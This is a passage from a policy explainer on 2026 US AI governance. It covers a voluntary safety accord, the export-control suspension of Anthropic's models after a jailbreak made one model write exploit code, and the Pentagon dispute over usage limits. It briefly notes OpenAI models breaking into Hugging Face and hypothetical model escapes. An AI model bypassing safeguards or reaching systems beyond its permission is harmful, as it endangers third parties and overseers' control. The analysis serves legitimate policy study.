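These promises are more definite than anything in the September text, but they still give the companies a lot of discretion. Stan points out that no date applies to the auditors' work, so a company that hired an auditor on December 31 and never received a report would have kept its December promise. The auditors may also start a month before the companies have minimum standards for them to test. The board committee may therefore have no audit to read when it meets in January, and the companies promised only to "aim" for that meeting. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external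 auditor*, the controls should ensure that models don't access systems "in unexpected ways." A company that had expected its model to misbehave could argue that this wording doesn't cover the misbehavior, although the phrase "unintended ways" in the September text would make that argument harder.

By 6 December none of the deadlines had passed, so it is too early to say whether the companies will meet them.

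### Why not just pass a law?

The best argument for voluntary agreements is speed. If the six companies keep to the schedule, they will have outside auditors about three months after signing the accord, while Illinois's audit requirement doesn't start until 2028. Agreements are also easier to change. One meeting in December added five deadlines, while amending a statute requires going through a legislature.

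Cooperation can also give officials access to people and information that a statute would have trouble reaching, as in the ChatGPT Agent tests. A company under a legal order tends to hand over only what the order lists, while engineers who want help with a problem will explain how their system works. Vance has said the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

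Trump went further and argued that outsiders would struggle to examine the models. "They're very complex," he told reporters, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. That is a poor argument for letting the companies police themselves, since his own Commerce Department employs people to examine these models.

The first arguments against voluntary agreements are that their wording is vague and breaking them has no consequences, so a careless company can sign without giving anything up. In the earlier example of two developers deciding whether to cut their testing, a promise without a penalty doesn't change either developer's incentives. Such a promise can still help a company that already wants to be careful, because its safety staff can point to it when a colleague wants to skip a test.

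A more serious worry is that promises replace law. The accord came five weeks before the midterm elections. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A signing ceremony can ease such public pressure without changing much inside the companies. Duball describes the pact as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump continues to oppose. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers can reduce the harms.

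The record so far doesn't show that voluntary promises usually block laws. The 2023 pledges came three months before a binding federal reporting rule, and the frameworks promised at Seoul became the core of three state laws. It's also unclear whether the accord stopped any particular bill, since Congress was already deadlocked and Johnson called consensus "elusive." The danger would be much greater if Congress accepted the accord as a reason to preempt the state laws, because that would replace duties an attorney general can enforce with unenforceable promises.

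### What makes a promise checkable

A promise can be checked only if it specifies an observable act and a deadline. When companies promised to publish a framework by the Paris summit, everyone could see which ones had missed the date. A company can hardly break a promise to have "robust internal controls," because it decides what "robust" means.

Many important promises concern things the public can't see, such as the security of model weights, so someone with access has to check them and report to people outside the company. The testing center has access, but the agreements don't require it to publish what it finds, and the accord's auditors report to the board. Even a short public statement of what an auditor examined, what it could not examine and which problems remained open would give outsiders more information than the 2023 pledges did. Companies should also have to announce changes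 to their promises, so that outsiders don't check compliance with an outdated version.

Existing law can help make a checkable promise enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission has long treated a company's false statements about its privacy practices as deception, and it could try the same approach with a company that falsely claimed to have an auditor. It would need a specific false statement, so it could do little with a text that says only what companies "should" do. California offers a more direct route. If a large developer writes the accord's controls into its SB 53 safety framework, the state attorney general can seek a penalty when the developer fails to follow them.

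The signatories could do much of this without waiting for Congress. The roadmap they must already announce by 31 December could include the auditor's name, the scope of the audit and the date they will publish the results.

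## How did Washington control model releases without a licensing law?

In June 2026 the Trump administration used an export control letter to force a frontier model off the market, although no federal statute lets officials approve or reject AI models. Two weeks later a second developer held back a release at the administration's request. Both actions came within a month of a presidential order that disclaimed any licensing requirement.

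### From Mythos to the June order

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos and limited its preview to about 150 organizations because of the model's hacking ability. Officials then drafted an order asking developers to show the government such models 90 days before release. Trump rejected the draft in May, hours before he was due to sign it, and said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, David Sacks reportedly led opposition to the draft. When the final version cut the period to 30 days, Sacks called the change a "game changer" because developers could take part without delaying their releases.

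Trump signed that version on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model" based on the agency's classified test of its hacking ability. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners," and can help choose those partners.

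Only the second step is voluntary. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a group that favors light regulation of technology, wrote that developers can decline to join the program but can't decline the NSA's designation.

Section 3(c) of the order bars officials from using section 3 to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." The restriction applies only to section 3, and a later clause preserves any powers agencies have under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore impose a license requirement ten days later without breaching the order. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

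### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a "jailbreak," a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Their report reached the government. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

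At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving foreign nationals access to either model, wherever they lived. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the danger. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. By midnight, Anthropic had switched off both models for every customer.

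The government relaxed the ban in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick let specified American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. On 30 June, he lifted the license requirement for both models, and Fable returned the next day.

Anthropic had made concessions in the meantime, which it described in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding work more often. It also promised to expand the government's early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to provide computing power for government research.

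On 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had planned to release the model widely, but at the government's request it limited the launch to a small group of partners, 20 according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Stack. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company said such a process should not become "the long-term default," but accepted the limit as the best route to a wider release within weeks.

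That release followed in July. Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light," but the White House's position was that it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*.

### How an export letter can switch off a model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian items that have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules, which require companies to get a license before sending certain items to certain places or people. The rules also cover technical information, which can count as exported even if it never leaves the country. If an American company shows controlled blueprints to a Chinese engineer in Ohio, the law treats this as an export to China, which lawyers call a "deemed export."

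BIS usually imposes such controls through public rules, but it can also send a company a private "is informed" letter, which immediately requires the company to have a license for a particular kind of transaction. BIS has often used these letters to stop sales of chips to particular buyers in China. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found that export controls had not been used to restrict access to an AI model before this case.

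The ban in the letter to Anthropic applied only to foreigners, but the company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time. An AI company may know a customer's email address, payment details and approximate location, none of which reveals citizenship. In those records, a French student in Boston looks much like her American roommate. Serving the wrong person could have brought penalties, so the only safe way to comply was to serve nobody.

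Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government knew this and wanted the model off the market for Americans too. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses. That fits Transformer's theory but doesn't prove it.

The ban also shut out people who could have helped. Rozenshtein pointed out that controls on Anthropic's foreign staff might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The European Union lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the ban applied to its foreign staff as it did to everyone else abroad.

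### Is using a model an export?

The government's legal theory depends on what it considered Anthropic to be exporting. Model weights are the easiest to treat as an export because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive Fable's weights, which stay on the company's servers. A control on weights alone would have affected some of Anthropic's foreign employees but not ordinary users.

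Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology, for instance if they contained information necessary for building a cyberweapon. However, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and didn't identify any forbidden kind of answer.

The last theory, based on access to the running model, is the broadest and the hardest to defend. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone does not count as releasing a technology, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law already covered it.

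The government's best reply is that access could amount to a slow transfer of the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule exempts that version. If the possibility of laborious copying doesn't bring that software under the rule, it is hard to see why it should bring a chatbot under it.

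The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by people from specified countries, including China and Russia. But it applied the restriction to all foreigners, including Canadians and Britons, and did not say which military-intelligence use the models enabled.

### What could the company do about it?

Bloomberg (2026) reported that Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a license. That procedure suits a manufacturer shipping a machine to a known buyer much better than a company with hundreds of millions of users.

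Anthropic could also have sued, arguing that access isn't an export and that Commerce had therefore exceeded its powers. It could have made constitutional arguments about free access to information, and the export rules' exemption for software that is already widely disseminated might have covered Fable. But the 2018 act exempts Commerce's export decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute companies normally use to challenge a federal agency, so Anthropic couldn't simply have asked a judge to strike down the letter as arbitrary or badly explained. Courts also tend to defer to the government on national security, and a full case would have taken far longer than 18 days.

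Another company, Legion Legaltech, did sue on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington. The government lifted the controls a week later, which let it argue that the judge had nothing left to decide.

Anthropic called the affair a "misunderstanding" and negotiated. It was already in court with the Pentagon over a separate contract. Negotiating was probably the quickest way to get its product back, but it spared the government from having to defend its reading of export law against the company most affected, and BIS can send a similar letter to the next developer.

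### The argument that this is licensing

De facto licensing means companies seek approval that no law requires, because going without it has become too risky. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned in June that the president's voluntary order could become "de facto compliance expectations." Ten days after the order, Anthropic lost its newest models.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that the administration's steps together created a licensing regime, though no single step did. The administration restricted Anthropic after it refused a request. OpenAI agreed to the next request within two weeks, then waited for what the press described as permission. Conner is certain that OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic.

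The best evidence for his view is the testimony that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave to a House committee in July. Representative Ami Bera questioned whether officials could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order, according to S&P Global (2026). Kessler is the official who issues the letters, so a company that hears this from him has good reason to treat the voluntary review as compulsory.

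Most of these critics don't object to government power over dangerous models. Transformer agrees that private companies shouldn't decide alone what risks society must bear, but calls this "the worst version" of licensing because officials acted after release and without agreed thresholds. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He worries more that secret discretion would let officials abuse their power. They could, for example, give one political party early access to a new model before an election, or demand changes to a model's political content as a condition of release. He doesn't allege that either has happened. Rozenshtein thinks Congress must set standards and a process if Washington intends to switch models on and off.

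"Licensing" is still an imperfect description because releasing a model without approval remains legal unless the developer receives a letter. Only one company is publicly known to have received one for its models. OpenAI could have refused the request and launched. Whether approval is legally required would matter to a judge, but much less to a company deciding whether to release a finished model next week.

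### The administration's case

The danger was real. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, and that Fable 5 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. Anyone who fully defeated those safeguards would have had the hacking abilities that Anthropic thought too dangerous for general release.

Sacks gave the fullest public defense of the letter, which Rozenshtein summarizes. Sacks said a credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon." He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and reluctantly used export controls as a last resort when the company refused. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, describes the legal logic as stopping the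 export first and settling the technical facts later, because a model that might help foreign hackers would otherwise remain available to them during the dispute.

Speed is the strongest part of this case. The government acted three days after the release, loosened the restriction after two weeks and removed it once Anthropic had improved its safeguards. Kessler defended this flexibility at the hearing, saying he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security." He also acknowledged that other departments had not reviewed the letter. An ordinary license application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but an "is informed" letter doesn't require their agreement.

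The evidence about this particular jailbreak is weaker. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. It also reported that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Kessler also cited CAISI when a member asked who had assessed the risk. Both accounts could be true if officials thought that even very strong safeguards weren't enough for this model, but the government hasn't published its assessment. The public evidence favors Anthropic, but most of it comes from Anthropic's own tests.

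A better argument for the government is that the jailbreak showed, within days of launch, that Fable's safeguards could fail, and nobody could be sure the next failure would be as harmless. But the same is true of every frontier model, and Anthropic warned that applying this standard across the industry would halt essentially all new releases.

Both sides lacked an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed a scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria:

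- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it enables
- how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people can find it

Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if weaker models could do the same work, as Anthropic's evidence indicates. A source told Axios that an agreed scale might have averted the export controls. Developers have an interest in a scale that rates most jailbreaks as minor, so the government would need to run its own tests of the scoring.

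### Objections from the industry's allies

Sacks defended the action against Anthropic but objected when the administration also held back OpenAI. In late June he recalled that Trump had promised to win the AI race by being "pro-innovation," and wrote, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* describes a wider split among people who had supported the president's approach. Sacks had secured the order's clause against licensing because he feared the biggest developers would capture a licensing system, so he could consistently accept one emergency measure and still oppose making such measures routine.

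Adam Thierer, the defender of "permissionless innovation," was harsher, telling Nolan that the administration seemed "destined to give us something far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy. Biden's order had required companies to report their test results but didn't stop them from releasing a model.

Investors disliked the uncertainty even when they accepted regulation. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear rules but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target." Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, argued that developers improve quickly because they keep overtaking one another. A government that controls the timing of releases could slow that competition.

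Chinese models strengthen the objection, because BIS can't shut them off with a letter. Axios reported that in two security evaluations, Chinese systems matched the best American ones on cybersecurity. If those results are right, withholding an American model for a few weeks would do little to keep such capabilities from foreign hackers, while American companies would lose sales and their customers would lose a tool for defense.

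The research firm Gartner called the shutdown the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited it as a reason never to rely on a single option, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment doubted that such reactions abroad would worry the administration much, because no other country comes close to the United States in data centers and chips.

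### How the practice differs from a licensing law

Licensing laws vary, but most share some basic protections for applicants. The table compares them with what Washington did in 2026.

| | Typical licensing law | Washington's practice |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | The agency publishes the standard that applicants must meet | The NSA's threshold is classified, and the White House has not published its August framework |
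| Evidence | The applicant submits evidence, and the agency gives reasons if it refuses | Lutnick's letter gave no specifics, and officials described the jailbreak to Anthropic orally |
| Timing | The agency decides before release | The export letter came three days after release; the voluntary review comes beforehand |
| Equal treatment | The same rule applies to all comparable products | Anthropic received a binding letter and OpenAI a request; the August framework leaves out open models |
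| Appeal | The applicant can contest a refusal within the agency and then in court | The developer can apply for a license, negotiate or sue on narrow grounds |

Licensing would have drawbacks too. It would require every covered developer to wait for approval, including those with harmless models, whereas the 2026 practice affected two companies for a few weeks. A licensing agency could also take much longer than 30 days.

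Unequal treatment damaged the government's credibility most. The administration reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities, and Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the restriction on Anthropic, which he was fighting in court. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that Commerce could end speculation about its motives by explaining the threat and whether other models shared it. If the danger was as serious as Sacks described, the administration would also have benefited from publishing its reasons.

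Secrecy is harder to judge, because publishing a detailed test of hacking ability could help attackers or let developers train their models to score below the threshold. This is a reason to classify the test questions, but not to hide who conducts the review, how long it lasts or how a company can contest the result.

### How releases work now

The June order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. The White House announced on 3 August that they had met the deadline, and it reviewed the framework with selected companies the next day. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The White House decided not to publish the framework, although the order doesn't classify it. An official told Axios that the administration wouldn't necessarily share a document widely just because it was unclassified.

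Most public information about the framework comes from people at the briefings, whose accounts appear in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer doesn't release, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. It doesn't clearly define either condition. It includes an explicit assurance that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

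From the order and these accounts, a release now seems to work as follows:

1. The developer asks the government whether its new model is covered.
2. If it is, the developer may submit a nearly finished version for up to 30 days. Officials from several agencies examine it in a high-security environment that logs everyone who uses it.
3. The developer and the government choose trusted partners for early access.
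4. The developer decides when to release the model more widely.

No law requires a developer to take any of these steps, and no published rule lets officials veto the last one. But a developer that skips the review or ignores a request to wait risks receiving a letter like the one Anthropic received.

Under the framework, Axios reported, "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. The wording doesn't make clear whose employees, but Nolan took it to include the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would briefly restrict internal deployment, which state laws barely cover. The restriction would come late, however, because officials asked for models close to launch, and a company may have used a model internally for months by then.

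Open models are exempt, so their developers avoid a review, but some of these developers worry that customers will prefer models the government has examined. The exemption also covers the Chinese open models that Washington fears most. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified further possible gaps in the order itself: major developers could decline to take part, and 30 days could be too short to find the risks.

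Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked the White House in September to publish the framework. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The White House accord of 29 September doesn't answer those questions, because its commitments concern companies' internal controls and auditors rather than the government's review.

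## What happens when the government is also a customer?

When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's newest models off the market in June 2026, Anthropic had already been in court for three months against the Defense Department, one of its customers. The Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) had wanted to use Claude without two restrictions in Anthropic's terms. When Anthropic refused, the department labeled it a supply chain risk. Vincent (2026) notes in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* that officials typically reserve this label for foreign adversaries.

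### How agencies buy and run a frontier model

An agency can buy a model directly from its developer, through a central purchasing office, or inside another company's product. Anthropic sold Claude in all three ways, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. A month later the General Services Administration, which buys for other federal agencies, arranged to supply Claude to all three branches of government. Contractors built Claude into their own products. Through Palantir and Amazon, Claude became the first frontier model on the government's classified networks.

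Officials spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before they gave it a top-secret clearance. The company supplies a special version of Claude, called Claude Gov, and the department and its cloud providers test each new release before approving it. Once a model is running on the department's systems, Anthropic can't read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To update it, the company has to train a replacement and the department has to install it.

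A usage policy is the part of a developer's contract that limits what customers may do with its model. Commercial versions of Claude also have safeguards that can intervene when someone makes a harmful request. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records risk scores. Anthropic can't see those scores, so it has to trust the department to follow the policy. The policy for the military was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

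### The quarrel over "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff, and told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Amodei argued in emails that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without human control, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

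The department objected that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. Press reports connected the questioning to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

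On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. Otherwise Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had already offered to help the department move to another supplier.

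At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that relied on it six months to do so. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic."

OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress. Hegseth's January order presumably required this contract, too, to allow any lawful use. OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer," which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked staff memo. Amodei had an interest in criticizing a rival's deal, but a safety layer would restrict the military only if it could block something the department considered lawful, which Hegseth had said no vendor could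 do. Some OpenAI and Google employees later filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, in their personal capacities.

### Two laws, two courts

The department designated Anthropic under two statutes, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the 2018 supply chain act sends such cases straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

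| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What might they do? | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system | Similar acts, but also "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
| Which court? | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit only |
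| Result | Judge Rita Lin set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | The court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

Lin held that section 3252 is about covert sabotage, and that a company which openly insists on contract terms isn't a saboteur. She also found that the department broke its own rules. The under secretary for intelligence should have written the risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. His reasons then changed. In March he warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later, after the company denied having the access to do that, he wrote only about the risk that the company would tamper with future versions.

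Lin also concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. In his assessment, Michael complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Yet on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here." The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors doing other business with Anthropic. Lin's ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

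The D.C. Circuit took a different view of a broader law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the reasoning of Judge Gregory Katsas, whom Judge Neomi Rao joined. Under the 2018 act, he wrote, the question is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Because Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each version, and the department can't keep using an old version forever, Katsas found a risk that the company would deny the military a function it needed, however noble its motives. He found no retaliation, because in his view the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. He also found that any failure to give notice beforehand was harmless, since the department had later heard the company's arguments and rejected them.

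Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the verbs around it, such as "sabotage," and concluded that it covers only deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On the facts, Lin's account is more convincing. A department that truly feared sabotage would hardly have told the company it suspected that a deal was close. But the D.C. Circuit didn't need to find that the department feared sabotage, so the outcome depends on how broadly one reads "manipulate." The majority's reading has no obvious limit. Every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

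The designation under the 2018 act remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Seventeen former officials, including national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, supported the request. They pointed out that no other court can revisit the question, so the decision governs every defense contractor. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

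### Who decides what the military may do with a model?

One side holds that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how to use force within the law, because voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the department, raises a practical objection in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He says "operational uncertainty" arises when a vendor of essential AI "reserves control over lawful military uses."

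Surveillance poses a problem for this principle. Suppose an agency lawfully buys location records, shopping histories and social media posts on 100 million Americans. If an analyst needed an hour to profile each person, the work would take 50,000 analysts a full year, so nobody would attempt it. A model could do it in days. If no law forbids combining the data, an "all lawful uses" clause permits it. Congress could pass such a law, but Congress and voters can't easily object to a classified program they don't know about. The department's own lawyers are also the first to decide what is lawful, and its internal checks have been weak. Bot Mutiny cites the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, as finding that the Pentagon's Responsible AI council didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

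The other side holds that a company may refuse to sell on terms it thinks dangerous, especially where the law is out of date. The former officials added that the department had never explained why it should be able to conduct mass domestic surveillance, or how autonomous weapons would fit its commitment to follow international law.

Weapons are the harder case for this side. Suppose drones and crewed boats attack an American base whose communications are jammed. They are coming too fast for officers to approve each shot, and the commander wants Claude to pick the targets. Anthropic's policy forbids it, and nobody can call the company for an exception. Unelected executives would have made a rule that could get soldiers killed. Anthropic could reply that it knows better than its customers how Claude fails, and that a model can also get people killed by mistaking a fishing boat for an attacker.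 It could add that the department can buy software built for base defense instead, and that the commander can ignore the policy, since nothing in Claude Gov enforces it. That last reply would fail if Anthropic had trained the limit into the model, which might then refuse in the middle of the attack. The D.C. Circuit is reasonably worried about this.

Both principles allow the parties to stop doing business with each other, as Amodei had offered to do. The department's best argument for going further is that canceling its own contract would leave Claude in its contractors' products. Katsas accepted that the department could make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could probably deal with subcontractors, and the department never explained why they couldn't. An order confined to military systems would have addressed this concern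 without the president's government-wide ban or Hegseth's attempt to cut off Anthropic's private business.

A vendor's refusal also gives the public little protection, because the department had another supplier within a day. Congress will have to pass a law for any limit on AI surveillance to last.

### Could the government compel a developer to sell?

The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used to obtain safety reports, also lets the president require a company to accept a contract he considers necessary for national defense and to fill it ahead of other orders. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by up to one year in prison. Hegseth raised the act on 24 February but chose the designation instead, so no court had to decide how far the act reaches.

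An order for Claude Gov on its existing terms would be the easiest to defend, since Anthropic already sold it. An order that removed the usage policy would be harder to defend. The Commerce Department's rules under the act let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment." Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The government could answer that the rule protects ordinary commercial terms such as price, and doesn't let a seller restrict what the military does with a product.

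The government would have an even harder time making Anthropic retrain Claude to do things it now refuses to do. The same rules let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and Anthropic could say that no such model exists. It could also claim that the First Amendment protects its choices about what Claude will say, an argument the courts have barely tested for AI models.

Forcing Anthropic to train a model is hard to reconcile with the department's other position. If officials can't trust the company to train the next version honestly, they gain little by forcing its engineers to train one. Lin treated Hegseth's threat as evidence against the designation, because invoking the act would have treated the company as essential to national security rather than a danger to it. A product can be both valuable and risky, but that doesn't explain why the department wanted the same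 product with fewer limits.

### Buying as a way of regulating

A government can achieve things through purchasing that frontier AI statutes don't. Without a new law, the Defense Department got a vetted supplier, tests before each release and control over when to install it. It could also ask by contract for incident reports within a day, an outside audit, or proof that the developer keeps hacking tests off the internet. Security that a developer builds for one demanding customer may also protect its other models.

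These conditions bind only companies that want the sale, and they may cover only the version the government buys. A contract for Claude Gov, for example, does not cover a research model that escapes from a test. The money is also modest, since an agreement worth $200 million over two years brings in at most $100 million a year, or 0.25% of revenue for a company the size of OpenAI. The government has far more leverage if it also threatens a developer's business with contractors. Anthropic estimated that the February and March measures, if they stood, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. But that leverage comes from blacklisting a company, which is a crude way to enforce a safety standard.

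A buyer can also use its contracts to weaken safeguards. Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause is a procurement condition that he imposed by memo, without a vote in Congress.

Buying from a company can also make a government reluctant to regulate it. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department had moved about 90% of its classified work off Claude by September, more than six months after the designation. Michael called its earlier reliance on a single model a mistake. An official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent that it does in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. Agencies that depend this heavily on a model will resist an order to suspend it, even a justified one. Parts of the government wanted Anthropic's models throughout the lawsuits. The NSA reportedly began deploying Mythos in April, and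 Gold described the White House in *‘It feels like early COVID’* as working closely with the company.

The department punished Anthropic despite depending on Claude. That is only weak evidence against the worry, because the department was punishing Anthropic for insisting on limits and might treat a careless supplier differently. In September, two months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Michael told reporters how much military users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT.

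Using several suppliers, as the department now does, should make it easier to suspend any one of them. It would also help if someone other than the official negotiating a contract wrote the risk assessment, as the department's rules already required. Congress could put the most important safety conditions into procurement law so that a new secretary couldn't remove them by memo.

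## Who should check developers' safety claims?

Developers choose most of the safety tests for their own models, run them and write up the results. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all accepted that outsiders should examine frontier models before release, but they proposed different examiners. OpenAI wants a stronger version of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, along with private assessors certified by the center. Anthropic wants testing like the Federal Aviation Administration's. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants a new body funded mostly by the industry.

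### How an evaluation works

Suppose testers want to know whether a model could help an amateur hacker attack an electricity company. They would typically:

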